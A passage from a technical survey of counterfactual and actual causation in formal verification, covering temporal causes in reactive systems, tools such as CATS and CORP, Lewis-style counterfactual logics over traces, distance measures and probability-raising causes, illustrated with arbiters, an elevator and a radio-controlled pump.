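| First request removed | – | r1 | g1 | – |
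| First request removed, outputs at step 2 reset | – | r1 | – | – |

Without the first request, the arbiter is still idle when the second arrives, so the grant comes one step later, at step 2. The second request is a backup, like Billy's throw. A contingency may reset any output at any step to its observed value. The observed run had no grant at step 2, so the contingency can switch g1 off there. The arbiter then moves to a state that matches the new outputs, here the idle state, and continues from it. User 1 never gets a grant, so the first request satisfies PC2.

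The second request fails the counterfactual test. Removing only that request does not prevent the grant at step 1, and a contingency can't remove the grant because g1 was on at step 1 in the observed run.

Without contingencies, the cause would be "r1 at step 0 or at step 1", which includes a request that the arbiter ignored. Describing the effect more precisely also avoids this problem. If the effect is "g1 at step 1", the first request passes without a contingency. Contingencies are useful when the person asking knows only that a grant came at some point, or wants to explain why a system violated a specification that doesn't mention exact steps.

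### Why causation is not a trace property

Earlier work on accountability had conjectured that no trace property can express causation. Coenen and colleagues prove it for their definition, using two small systems with the single output e:

- **T1** has no inputs. It outputs nothing at step 0 and e at every later step.
- **T2** has one input, a. If a is off at step 0, T2 behaves like T1. If a is on at step 0, T2 never outputs e. Inputs after step 0 have no effect.

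Let π be the trace in which a is never on and e is on from step 1. Both systems have this trace, and it is the only trace of T1. Let C be "a is off at step 0" and E be *eventually* e.

1. In T2, C is a cause of E on π. The closest input sequence outside C has a on at step 0 only, and with these inputs e never comes on. PC3 also holds, because every input sequence in C leads to e.
2. In T1, C is not a cause, because nothing could have prevented e.
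3. Suppose there were a trace property P such that any system with the trace π satisfies P exactly when C is a cause of E on π in that system.
4. By step 1, T2 satisfies P, so all of T2's traces lie in P.
5. The only trace of T1 is π, which is also a trace of T2. It therefore lies in P, and T1 satisfies P.
6. C would then be a cause in T1, which contradicts step 2.

The argument works because a system that satisfies a trace property still satisfies it when some of its traces are removed. But removing traces can make a causal claim false, because those traces may have been the evidence that the effect was avoidable.

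The theorem applies even to the simplest task, checking one candidate cause for one effect on one trace. Contingencies play no part in it, because the only output they could change is e, and they could only switch it on. The result therefore holds for any definition that accepts the but-for cause in T2 and rejects it in T1. It shows that no single fixed set of acceptable traces can give the right answer for every system, but it does not show that causes are impossible to compute.

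One could object that T1 has fewer traces only because it lacks the input a. If both systems were deterministic and had the same inputs, each would have exactly one trace for each input sequence, so neither could have fewer traces. For such systems, and without contingencies, a suitable P exists. In the example, P would contain a trace if e never comes on when a is on only at step 0, and e eventually comes on when a is off at step 0. Because each input sequence has only one trace, "some trace with these inputs avoids the effect" means the same as "every trace with these inputs avoids it", which one can check trace by trace.

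The theorem does not depend on the missing input. Let T1 accept a but ignore it. Let T2 be nondeterministic, so that when a is on at step 0, T2 may either behave like T1 or stay silent. All of T1's traces are again traces of T2, and C is still a cause only in T2.

### The counterfactual automaton

As with the machine that leaked its secret input, testing a contingency can require a trace that the system cannot produce. The last row of the table is such a trace in the example with two requests. The method therefore checks for causes on an altered machine, called the counterfactual automaton, which can produce all the traces that contingencies allow. Coenen and colleagues adapted it from their work on hyperproperty violations. That version required each state to have a different combination of outputs and every possible combination to have a state.

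To build it, one needs the system and a lasso-shaped trace.

- Make one copy of the system for each position of the trace, counting the repeating part once.
- Let every step lead from one copy to the next, and from the last copy back to the one where the repeating part begins. The current copy then shows which observed outputs apply.
- Add one new input for each output. If the new input is off, the output follows the system's own transition. If it is on, the output takes its observed value at the next position.
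- After each step, let the automaton move to any state that has the resulting outputs.

The observed trace with two requests has three positions, the last of which repeats, so the four-state arbiter becomes an automaton with twelve states. Its new inputs are c1 for g1 and c2 for g2. The last row of the table is the run with no inputs at step 0 and both r1 and c1 at step 1. The request would normally lead to a grant, but c1 sets g1 to its observed value at step 2, which is off. The automaton moves to the idle state in the third copy and stays idle.

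If switching one output would produce a combination of outputs that no state has, such as both grants at once, the automaton has no transition for that reset.

### One formula that decides the question

PC1 and PC2 are easy to express as comparisons between traces of this automaton. PC3 is harder because it refers to all subsets of C, and a formula that quantifies over traces can't range over sets of traces. Coenen and colleagues prove that it is enough to check whether any single input sequence can be removed from C. A sequence in C can be removed if it can avoid the effect under some contingency, or if it is further from π than one of the closest sequences outside C.

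The property "r1 at step 0 or at step 1" illustrates the first case. The sequence with a request only at step 1 satisfies this property, but the table shows that the sequence can avoid the effect under a contingency. We can therefore remove that sequence from the property, so the property isn't minimal.

The resulting HyperQPTL formula requires the following:

- π satisfies C and E (PC1).
- For every closest input sequence σ outside C, some trace of the automaton has the same inputs as σ and violates E (PC2).
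- Every trace of the automaton that satisfies C also satisfies E (first part of PC3).
- No such σ is closer to π than an input sequence in C (second part of PC3).

A trace σ counts as closest if no other trace σ′ outside C is closer to π. The printed formula mistakenly puts "for all σ′" at the front, outside the implication that uses it, where the quantifier should be "there is a σ′". With "for all", every input sequence outside C has to avoid the effect, not just the closest ones. Suppose either of two inputs can switch on a light and only the first was on. The printed formula would reject the first input as a cause, because the light would also be on if the first input were off and the second on. The corrected formula is still in the same logic.

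Model checking HyperQPTL is decidable, so an algorithm can always determine whether C is a cause. The check needs HyperQPTL rather than HyperLTL because C and E may need helper propositions like q. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented the check in *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences*. Their tool confirmed that the request is not a cause in the alternating arbiter and that C is a cause only in T2.

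### What the method needs

Unlike the red-dot method, this one needs a model that gives the outputs for every input sequence, including unobserved ones. A log of the arbiter's past runs would include the right counterfactual runs only by chance, and it could not supply the contingencies.

Nondeterministic models are allowed, but they weaken the result. PC2 requires only one trace that avoids the effect, so a candidate can pass because the system might have made a different choice. If the system could also have avoided the effect with the observed inputs, it is doubtful whether those inputs caused it. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) restates the conditions so that there is a cause only if every trace with the observed inputs shows the effect.

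The observed trace must be lasso-shaped, because the automaton needs a finite number of copies. This is a mild restriction for counterexamples, since model checkers usually return them in this form. The formula only tests a given candidate C, but Finkbeiner and colleagues later showed how to construct one.

The most awkward requirement is that the outputs should determine the system's state. The responsive arbiter violates it because it has two states in which only g1 is on. It enters one after a request from user 1 alone, and then serves user 2 only if user 2 asks. It enters the other after both users ask at once, and then serves user 2 next regardless. A contingency that resets the outputs to g1 can lead to either state. This makes PC2 easier to satisfy, since one suitable state is enough, and PC3 harder, since the effect has to occur whichever state the automaton enters.

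Coenen and colleagues suggest adding auxiliary outputs that identify the state. This removes the ambiguity, but the cause may then depend on internal details that the designer could have chosen differently. Beutner and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that every state has its own outputs. They report that contingencies often lead to unintuitive results and prevent the discovery of causes, so their tool lets the user switch contingencies off. In the example with two requests, this would restore the cause that includes the ignored request.

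## Computing temporal causes, and what it costs

CATS, the tool Beutner and colleagues built to implement the HyperQPTL check, can also search for a cause if the user supplies a sketch, which is a formula with gaps. The tool fills the gaps by trying combinations of signals. The search is guaranteed to succeed only when *next* is the effect's sole temporal operator. In 2024, Finkbeiner and colleagues published the first algorithm that constructs the cause of any effect an automaton can describe, including every effect expressible in LTL.

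### A definition that determines the cause

They began by revising the definition. As before, the cause C is a set of input sequences, and one sequence is at least as close to the observed inputs as another if its changes are a subset of the other's. C is a cause of the effect if three conditions hold:

- **SAT.** The observed inputs lie in C, and every system trace with these inputs shows the effect.
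- **CF.** For every input sequence outside C, some sequence outside C is at least as close to the observed inputs and allows the system to avoid the effect. (It may be the same sequence.)
- **MIN.** No proper subset of C satisfies SAT and CF.

CF does not use closest sequences, so it still works when none exist, as with the candidate "infinitely often r1". If closest sequences always exist and the observed inputs allow only one trace, the definition agrees with PC1 to PC3.

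CF allows us to leave an input sequence out of C only if a sequence at least as close to the observed one avoids the effect, and MIN requires us to leave out all such sequences. C therefore contains an input sequence exactly when every system trace at least as close to the observed one shows the effect. This means there is at most one cause, and there is none only if the system could have avoided the effect with the observed inputs.

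Carelli and colleagues give an example with one input i and one output o. Once i has been on at two steps less than three apart, o stays on forever. In the observed trace, i is on only at steps 0 and 1, and the effect is "o infinitely often".

| Steps with i on | Changed steps | Effect? | In the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (observed) | none | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | no |
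| 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 2 | 1, 2 | yes | no |

The last sequence leads to the effect, but it is not in the cause because the sequence with i on only at step 0 is closer and avoids the effect. Any sequence with i on at both steps 0 and 1 is in the cause, because all closer sequences also have i on at these steps. The cause is therefore "i and *next* i".

If i had been on at every step, the cause would have been "at some point, i is on twice within three steps". Removing any single input would then make no difference, because many other pairs would remain.

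### Two complementations

The algorithm represents sets of sequences as Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite graph that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some path through the graph visits an accepting state infinitely often. Such automata easily express "there is a trace", but the description of the cause begins with "every system trace". The algorithm therefore constructs the complement of the cause first:

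1. It complements the automaton for the effect, which gives an automaton for traces without the effect.
2. It combines this automaton with the system and with an automaton that compares distances. The result accepts an input sequence if some system trace is at least as close to the observed one and lacks the effect.
3. It complements the result and fixes the observed trace, which must be lasso-shaped. The final automaton accepts exactly the sequences in the cause.

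Users who want contingencies can replace the system with the counterfactual automaton.

Each of the two complementations can increase the number of states exponentially. Both involve the effect, but only the second involves the system. The size of the cause is therefore at most doubly exponential in the size of the effect and roughly exponential in the size of the system. It grows linearly with the length of the observed trace.

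### Experiments with CORP

Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented the algorithm in a tool, CORP, and tested it on arbiters for up to four users who all make requests at every step. For an arbiter that grants access to each user in turn regardless of requests, CORP correctly returned the cause "true". For an arbiter that grants only what users request, the effect "infinitely often g0" had the cause "infinitely often r0". The table compares the simple measure of distance with an older one, which adds conditions to guarantee that closest sequences exist.

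| Users | System states | Time, older measure (s) | Time, simple measure (s) | States in the cause, older | States in the cause, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 215 | 24 |
| 4 | 46 | over 60 | 33.22 | – | 214 |

All these automata describe the same property, which an automaton with two states can express. An engineer could hardly read one with 214 states. CORP does not translate its results into formulas; Finkbeiner and colleagues worked those out by hand.

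CORP was also applied to faulty circuits designed by a neural network. One specification required that "i2 *until* i0" hold if and only if output o4 comes on infinitely often. The cause of the violation was that i0 was off at steps 0 and 1 and on at step 2, while i2 was off at step 1. Changing any one of these four values gives a trace that satisfies the specification. The causes in this test had between 2 and 60 states.

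CORP can also check a proposed cause by constructing the real one and comparing the two. On six of CATS's benchmarks, this took 0.11 seconds each, while CATS took between 0.72 and 22.84 seconds. In a separate test, CORP found causes in random systems with up to 1,000 states, and the number of states hardly affected the time. The effect in that test was a single event within the first ten steps, which is much easier to handle than an effect that must occur infinitely often.

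### What kind of property a cause can be

If an effect depends only on the first few steps, so does its cause. Carelli and colleagues looked for similar rules for effects on infinite traces. They asked whether the cause always belongs to the same class as the effect in Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's standard classification of temporal properties. They also proved how large the automaton for the cause can become for a system with n states.

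| Class | Typical form | Cause in the same class? | Worst-case size, order of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | *always* p | yes | 2^n |
| Guarantee | *eventually* p | yes | 2^n |
| Recurrence | p infinitely often | yes | 3^n |
| Obligation | combinations of safety and guarantee | no | – |
| Persistence | p from some step on | no | 2^(n log n) |
| Reactivity | anything a Büchi automaton can describe | yes | 2^(n log n) |

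The result for guarantee properties is useful in debugging. If a system violates *always* p, the effect is "*eventually* not p", so the cause is also a guarantee property. A finite prefix of the trace is enough to show that the cause occurred.

The counterexample for obligation properties has one input a, which is on at every step of the observed trace. The effect is "a is always on, or a is off at some step and on at the next". A sequence avoids this effect only if a goes off at some step and stays off. If a sequence has a on only finitely often, turning a on at every step before its last a gives a sequence that is at least as close to the observed trace and avoids the effect. The cause is therefore "a infinitely often", which is a recurrence property but not an obligation property.

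The dependence on the effect is doubly exponential in the worst case, even for safety and guarantee effects. Carelli and colleagues construct an effect with about m states whose cause requires every string of m bits to appear in the input. An automaton for the cause has to track which of the 2^m strings have appeared, and there are 2^(2^m) possible sets. No algorithm that outputs a Büchi automaton can avoid this growth.

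In practice, the size of the system probably matters more than the size of the effect, because the system is usually much larger. The bounds count states, and a circuit with 20 bits of memory can have over a million states. But the lower bounds come from specially constructed systems, and the arbiter with 46 states stayed far below them. The method seems practical for small controllers and protocol models, but nobody has shown that it works on industrial circuits.

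### Leaks shown by two traces

A violated hyperproperty needs different treatment because its counterexample consists of several traces. Coenen and colleagues define a cause as a set of input events, each being the value of an input at one step of one trace. Their conditions for a cause follow the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

In the machine that leaks its secret input hi through the public output lo, hi is never on in trace t1 and is on at steps 0 and 1 in trace t2. The violation has two causes, each sufficient to explain it: hi is off at step 0 of t1, and hi is on at step 0 of t2.

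The second cause needs the same kind of contingency as before, which here keeps lo on at step 2 of t2. Without it, the cause on t2 would also include the secret input at step 1.

To find causes, the algorithm merges the traces into one by giving the signals of each trace their own names. The requirement then becomes an ordinary LTL formula. A solver selects the inputs that forced the system's transitions, and the algorithm adds inputs that directly affect the formula. It then tests subsets of these candidates, smallest first. The method works only for requirements that quantify universally over traces. It can't handle requirements of the form "for every trace there is another", because a few traces aren't enough to establish that the other one is missing.

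Selecting the candidates this way can lose part of a cause. Suppose a light comes on at step 2 if input a was on at step 0 or input b was on at step 1, and that both inputs were on. Under the modified definition, a and b form a joint cause. But once a has been on, b makes no difference to the next transition, so the solver may leave it out, and the algorithm reports a alone. The paper's proof that no cause is lost does not cover the case where b could matter on the altered trace.

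Coenen and colleagues tested the method on six counterexamples, including faulty arbiters and a drone that follows another. The method found between 2 and 24 causes for each, in 0.06 to 1.5 seconds. An existing visualisation tool, HyperVis, highlights only signals that occur in the formula. On the leaking machine, it marks lo at step 1 of both traces but not the secret input.

### Violated timing requirements

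In real-time systems, the cause of a failure may be that a component waited too long or not long enough. In *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024) look for causes among both actions and delays. They model each component as a timed automaton, which is a state graph with clocks that can restrict when the component may take a transition. The specifications are written in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which adds time limits to the operators of LTL and can express deadlines such as "a grant follows every request within 5 time units".

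Their worked example is a violation of mutual exclusion. Two components must never be in their critical sections at the same time, and each stays in its section for exactly three time units. Component 1 enters at time 1 and component 2 at time 2, so they overlap from time 2 to time 4. There are four actual causes:

- component 1 waited only one time unit before it entered;
- component 2 waited only two;
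- component 1 entered;
- component 2 entered.

The third cause needs a contingency. If component 1 does not enter the critical section at time 1, its next action, at time 4, takes it into the section instead of out of it. Component 2 is still there until time 5, so both components would be in the section. The contingency sends component 1 to its original destination, outside the section.

A delay can take infinitely many values, so the method can't test each alternative separately. Instead, it builds an automaton that follows the observed run but leaves the suspected actions and delays open. A model checker then determines whether any run of this automaton avoids the violation. The algorithm searches the possible sets of events from the smallest up and from the largest down at the same time. If changing one set of events can avoid the violation, so can changing any set that contains it, which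 eliminates many candidates. For a given run and system, the difficulty grows with the size of the formula as it does in MITL model checking, which is EXPSPACE-complete and so can require exponential memory.

Tests on Fischer's protocol, a standard timing-based method of mutual exclusion, gave the following times for finding all causes.

| Processes | Events in the run | Without contingencies (s) | With contingencies (s) |
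|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 273 | 1,499 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.6 | 29 |
| 4 | 20 | 295 | 1,535 |

Search time depends far more on the length of the run than on the number of processes, because each event added to the run doubles the number of possible sets. Contingencies made the search here about four to six times slower without changing the causes, but they produced smaller causes on the mutual-exclusion example.

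### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe study notions that need no contingencies and are often easier to compute. A sufficient reason is a set of input events such that the effect occurs in every system trace containing them, and it is minimal if no proper subset is sufficient. For the biased arbiter, with both users making requests at every step, a minimal sufficient reason for "user 2 never gets a grant" is user 1's request at step 0.

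A minimal sufficient reason may not exist. If the effect is "infinitely often g1", any infinite set of user 1's requests is sufficient, and it is still sufficient after removing any one request. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also define temporal sufficient reasons, which are properties of the inputs that hold on the observed trace and guarantee the effect. The minimal one is the weakest such property, which always exists and is unique. It contains every input sequence that leads to the effect, so it doesn't depend on which of these sequences occurred.

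A minimal temporal sufficient reason can differ from a temporal cause. In one benchmark, an error occurs at step 2 if input a is on at step 0 or step 1. If a is on only at step 0, the temporal cause is "a at step 0", but the minimal temporal sufficient reason is "a at step 0 or step 1". If a is on at both steps, the two are the same.

A contrastive explanation is a system trace without the effect. It is minimal if no other trace without the effect requires only a proper subset of its input changes. In the biased arbiter, the only way to prevent "*eventually* g1" is to remove all of user 1's requests, so the minimal contrastive explanation is the trace in which only user 2 makes requests and gets grants. A minimal contrastive explanation changes at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason.

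Checking a sufficient reason, a temporal sufficient reason or a minimal contrastive explanation is PSPACE-complete, meaning it needs only polynomial memory and is as hard as LTL model checking. The paper's introduction appears to extend this result to minimal sets of events, but the proofs show only that checking these is at least as hard, with a doubly exponential upper bound. Constructing the minimal temporal sufficient reason is exponential in the effect, while constructing a temporal cause is doubly exponential.

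Frenkel and Rutman Moshe compared a prototype with CATS and CORP on small benchmarks.

| Task | Tool | Time per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Check a temporal cause | CATS | 0.52–20 s |
| Check a temporal sufficient reason | prototype | 0.38–0.98 s |
| Construct a temporal cause | CORP | 72–81 ms |
| Construct the minimal temporal sufficient reason | prototype | 12–13 ms |
| Find a minimal sufficient set of events | prototype | 1.0–7.0 s |
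| Find a minimal contrastive explanation | prototype | 0.8–1.0 s |

The tools answer different questions, so the reported times are not meant to rank them. An actual cause helps assign responsibility, a sufficient reason shows how to reproduce the outcome, and a contrastive explanation gives the smallest changes that would have avoided it. For an engineer repairing a system, the minimal temporal sufficient reason has the advantage of covering every input sequence that leads to the violation, including those unlike the observed one.

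But a sufficient reason that isn't minimal may be unrelated to the effect. In the alternating arbiter, the prototype accepted *eventually* r1 as a temporal sufficient reason for *eventually* g1, although *eventually* r1 is not a cause.

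## Counterfactual statements in temporal logic: the elevator example

The tools described so far start from an effect and search for its cause. An engineer may instead want to test one counterfactual, such as "if the elevator had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would have reached the top floor". Finkbeiner and Siber designed a logic for such statements and proved that an algorithm can decide whether they hold on an observed run.

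The elevator serves a bottom, middle and top floor. It starts at the bottom and goes up or down at every step, except that going up from the top or down from the bottom leaves it in place. In the observed trace, it alternates between up and down forever, so it never reaches the top floor.

### Traces as possible worlds

In Lewis's theory, "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true" is a claim about the possible worlds most similar to the actual one among those where φ is true. Finkbeiner and Siber use traces that follow the elevator's rules as the possible worlds. They judge similarity as with temporal causes, by comparing sets of changes, which here are changes to the actions.

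Here φ is *eventually* (up and *next* up), and ψ is *eventually* top. Every second action is already "up", so changing a single "down" is enough to make φ true. The table shows the first three of the closest traces.

| Changed step | Actions at steps 0 to 5 | Floors at steps 0 to 5 | First at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (observed) | up, down, up, down, up, down | bottom, middle, bottom, middle, bottom, middle | never |
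| 1 | up, **up**, up, down, up, down | bottom, middle, top, top, middle, top | step 2 |
| 3 | up, down, up, **up**, up, down | bottom, middle, bottom, middle, top, top | step 4 |
| 5 | up, down, up, down, up, **up** | bottom, middle, bottom, middle, bottom, middle | step 6 |

There is one such trace for every odd step. The elevator reaches the top in all of them, so the statement is true.

### When no trace is closest

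The simplest definitions of "would" and "might" are "in all the closest traces where φ is true" and "in some of them", but there may be no closest traces, as with the candidate "infinitely often r1". Another example is the statement "if the elevator had from some point on only moved down, it would from some point on have stayed at the bottom". Its antecedent is true of a trace that only moves down from step 0 on. A trace that copies the observed actions until step 2 and then only moves down is closer, one that copies them until step 4 is closer still, and so on without end.

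With no closest traces to check, the simple definition would make this statement true, but also "it would have stayed at the *top*". Lewis rejected the assumption that closest worlds always exist, known as the limit assumption, and his definitions do not need it:

- **Would:** either no trace satisfies φ, or some trace T satisfies φ and every trace at least as close as T satisfies "φ implies ψ".
- **Might:** some trace satisfies φ, and for every trace that satisfies φ, there is one at least as close that satisfies both φ and ψ.

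In the definition of "would", T acts as a threshold. For the statement about the bottom floor, T can be the trace that moves down from the start, since every closer trace that satisfies φ also ends up at the bottom. No trace can serve as the threshold for the statement about the top floor, so that statement is false.

### When two traces are not comparable

Lewis also assumed that one can compare any two worlds. This fails for the traces in the table because one changes step 1, another changes step 3, and neither set of changes contains the other.

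Suppose we ask whether the elevator would have been at the top *at step 2* if it had at some point moved up twice in a row. Only one of the closest traces has it there, so "would" should be false and "might" should be true. Lewis's definitions give the opposite results. The trace that changes step 1 can serve as the threshold, because the only other trace at least as close is the observed one, where φ is false. This makes "would" true. "Might" is false because of the trace that changes step 3. It satisfies φ, but neither it nor anything closer has the elevator at the top at step 2. (The traces that Finkbeiner and Siber use to make this point each change two actions and so aren't the closest, but the results are the same.)

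They therefore add two operators:

- **Universal would:** either no trace satisfies φ, or for every trace that satisfies φ, there is a threshold at least as close.
- **Existential might:** some trace T satisfies φ, and for every trace that satisfies φ and is at least as close as T, there is one at least as close again that satisfies both φ and ψ.

The universal "would" is false for the statement about step 2 because no threshold is at least as close as the trace that changes step 3. The existential "might" is true, with the trace that changes step 1 as T. If all traces are comparable, the new operators agree with Lewis's.

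### Minimal counterfactuals

A true counterfactual can still have an antecedent that is too specific. "If the elevator had moved up at steps 0 and 1, it would have been at the top at step 2" is true, but the observed elevator did move up at step 0. A minimal counterfactual also requires that no weaker antecedent would do. With the universal "would", the minimal antecedent here is "up at step 1". (Finkbeiner and Siber add "or at the top at step 2", but this elevator cannot get there without moving up at step 1.)

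Negating the minimal antecedent gives "down at step 1". Under the conditions SAT, CF and MIN, this is also the temporal cause of the elevator not being at the top at step 2.

### What an algorithm can decide

The full logic combines QPTL formulas with all these operators. It is decidable whether some trace satisfies a given formula, and whether a given lasso-shaped trace does. Both the system's rules and the closeness relation must be expressible in QPTL, as they are for the elevator.

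The proof replaces each counterfactual with quantifiers over traces. The universal "would" becomes a statement about three traces that follow the rules:

for every π1 that satisfies φ, there is a π2 that satisfies φ and is at least as close as π1, such that every π3 at least as close as π2 satisfies "φ implies ψ".

This is a HyperQPTL formula, and a model checker can evaluate it on a system that produces every possible trace. Minimal counterfactuals refer to all possible antecedents, so they must first be translated into an equivalent formula that refers only to traces. The set of traces is fixed in advance, so this is ordinary model checking and avoids the undecidable problem of determining whether some set of traces satisfies a HyperQPTL formula.

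The complexity of QPTL is non-elementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it, and each counterfactual adds further alternations between "for every" and "there is". Finkbeiner and Siber suggest restricting the formulas to LTL, for which efficient tools exist, but they report no implementation.

The logic does not allow counterfactuals inside temporal operators or inside each other. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) remove this restriction, add an operator for what an agent knows, and prove that model checking is still decidable for finite-state systems. The extended logic can express the requirement that whenever a job applicant gets no offer, the applicant knows of attributes that might have led to one. They compare two hiring systems with the same traces. The applicant can work out what went wrong in the system that shows the recruiter's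 preferences after each decision, but in the other knows only that something should have been different.

### Choosing a distance

Instead of comparing sets of changes, one can measure distance with a number, as Groce's metric does for programs. Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023), in *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, study three such measures:

- the **prefix distance** is 2^−n, where n is the number of steps before two paths first differ;
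- the **Hamming distance** is the number of steps at which their labels differ;
- the **Levenshtein distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of labels into the other.

If distance is a number, any two traces can be compared. Under the Hamming distance on the elevator's actions, for example, all the single changes in the table have distance 1, so Lewis's original operators give the right results for step 2. However, every trace that eventually only moves down differs from the observed one at infinitely many steps, so all of these traces are infinitely far away and the measure can't distinguish between them.

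Under the prefix distance, a trace is closer the later it first differs from the actual trace. No trace with two moves up in a row is then the closest, and an odd statement becomes true: "if the elevator had at some point moved up twice in a row, it would not have reached the top in the first hundred steps". This statement is false under the Hamming distance.

Parreaux and colleagues avoid such endless chains by looking at a simpler kind of cause. The candidate is a set of states that the observed path visited, and the effect is that the path reached, or avoided, certain end states. The candidate is a cause if some path avoids it and all the closest paths that avoid it also avoid the effect. They give an example in which the choice of distance changes the result:

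| Path | Labels | States shared at the start | Labels that differ | Effect occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, through the candidate | a, b, c, d | – | – | yes |
| First detour | a, b, c, d | 1 | 0 | no |
| Second detour | a, b, a, d | 1 | 1 | yes |

If the prefix distance compares states, both detours are equally close and one of them leads to the effect, so the candidate is not a cause. The candidate is a cause under the Hamming distance, because only the first detour is closest. It would also be a cause under a prefix distance that compared labels, so the choice of labels matters as much as the choice of measure.

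Checking a candidate takes polynomial time for all three distances. For the Hamming distance, the algorithm removes the candidate states and gives each remaining state a weight of 1 if its label differs from the observed one at that step, and 0 otherwise. If the effect is reaching a bad state, the candidate is a cause exactly when the shortest path to a bad state is longer than the shortest path to any end state. This check takes far less computation than deciding formulas with several trace quantifiers, but it covers only reachability and safety. Parreaux and colleagues suggest the Hamming distance for systems that proceed in layers and the Levenshtein distance where labels are actions. They leave it to future experiments to determine which distance gives sensible causes in which situations.

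### Are structural equations needed?

A true counterfactual is not enough to establish causation. If one event has two effects, the closest world without the earlier effect may also lack the event itself, so the later effect seems to depend on the earlier one. Halpern and Pearl avoid this with interventions, which remove the earlier effect without changing what caused it.

*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the same causes without interventions. Each world consists of a set of causal rules and truth values that satisfy them. World A is at least as close to the actual world as world B if A keeps all the actual rules that B keeps and changes only values that B also changes. "Would" means "in all the closest worlds", and "might" means "in at least one of the closest worlds".

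Their theorem states that a conjunction X of facts about endogenous variables is an actual cause of φ, under Halpern's modified definition, exactly when:

1. X is true;
2. if every variable in X had the opposite value, φ might be false;
3. however one sets only some of these variables, or none, φ would still be true.

The exogenous variables keep their actual values throughout. The theorem assumes that all variables are binary and that the rules are acyclic equations, with at most one per variable.

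The definition does not mention contingencies because the closeness relation produces them. In the bottle story, if Suzy had not thrown, the equation for her throw would have to go. The closest worlds then differ in which other equations they give up to keep more of the actual values:

| Equations given up | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST, SH | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
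| ST, BH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ST, BH, BS | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottle is whole in the third row, so it might have survived without Suzy's throw, and her throw is a cause. That row has the same values as the contingency that holds BH at 0. If Billy had not thrown, only his equation would have to be dropped, and the bottle would still shatter. The theorem therefore removes interventions from the definition, but the modeller still has to supply the equations.

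Halpern and Pass define causation without structural equations, in any model that has states and assigns truth values to counterfactuals. A is a cause of B if both are true, A is minimal, and there is some true statement C such that if A were false and C still true, B would be false. If C can only be a conjunction of statements giving variables' actual values, this definition agrees with Halpern's earlier one in causal models. For the two to agree in Lewis-style models that match an acyclic causal model, C must also be allowed to limit A's variables to their actual values and one alternative.

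The definition depends heavily on which statements can be used as C. Suppose C could be "Billy throws or the bottle is whole". C is true because Billy throws. If he had not thrown and C were still true, the bottle would be whole, so his throw would pass the test. The same construction works for any two true statements.

Limiting C to conjunctions in a Lewis-style model can also change the result. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob running away from a bomb that he could have defused with a 100-digit code. Under Halpern's definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion, because some code would have worked. If C is limited to conjunctions, it is a cause only if Bob would have entered the right code, which seems more reasonable. But if the code has only one digit, Halpern's result seems better.

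For reactive systems, this definition can sometimes replace the altered machine that contingencies require. One example is the responsive arbiter that received two requests in a row and ignored the second, with its traces up to some fixed length as the worlds. Let C be "no grant to user 1 at step 2". In the closest trace where C holds and the first request is absent, the second request is absent too, and user 1 gets no grant. The first request therefore passes the test and the second does not, which is the same result that contingencies give.

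This does not work for the machine that leaked its secret input. None of its runs matches the contingency, so the counterfactual is vacuously true, and one still needs the altered machine.

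## Causes that raise the probability of a failure

The counterfactual tests described so far require that the effect not occur without the cause. In a system with random faults, a cause often fails this requirement, since a message may get through a noisy channel and get lost on a clear one. A weaker test checks whether the cause makes the effect more likely.

In this example, a controller sends a stop command to a pump by radio, and the failure we want to explain is that the command gets lost. All the numbers for this system are invented.

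| Channel | Probability of this channel | Probability of losing the command on it | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Busy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Clear | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The overall probability of failure is 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.16. This model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

### Strict and global causes

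*On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of probability-raising cause. Each is a set C of states that the system reaches before the failure.

- **Strict:** for each state c in C, the probability of failure, given that the run reaches c before any other state in C, is higher than the overall probability of failure.
- **Global:** the probability of failure, given that the run reaches C at all, is higher than the overall probability of failure.

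Each state in C must also be reachable without passing through another state in C, which excludes redundant states.

The set {noisy} is both a strict and a global cause, since the probability of failure after "noisy" is 0.6, which is more than the overall probability of 0.16. The set {noisy, busy} is a global cause, because the probability of failure after reaching it is (0.12 + 0.03) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.3. It isn't a strict cause, because the probability after "busy" is only 0.1. Every strict cause is a global cause, since the probability for the set is a weighted average of the probabilities for its states.

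The strict version suits an engineer who wants to know which states to avoid. The global version is more useful if a monitor can't tell some states apart. For example, a monitor that only detects that the channel isn't clear has to treat "noisy" and "busy" as the same state.

A busy channel loses five times as many commands as a clear one, but it isn't a cause by itself because the definition compares each state with the average over all runs, and the noisy channel raises that average. If an engineer eliminated the noise and the other two channels kept their relative frequencies, the average would fall to 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05, and "busy" would become a strict cause.

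### When the controller has a choice

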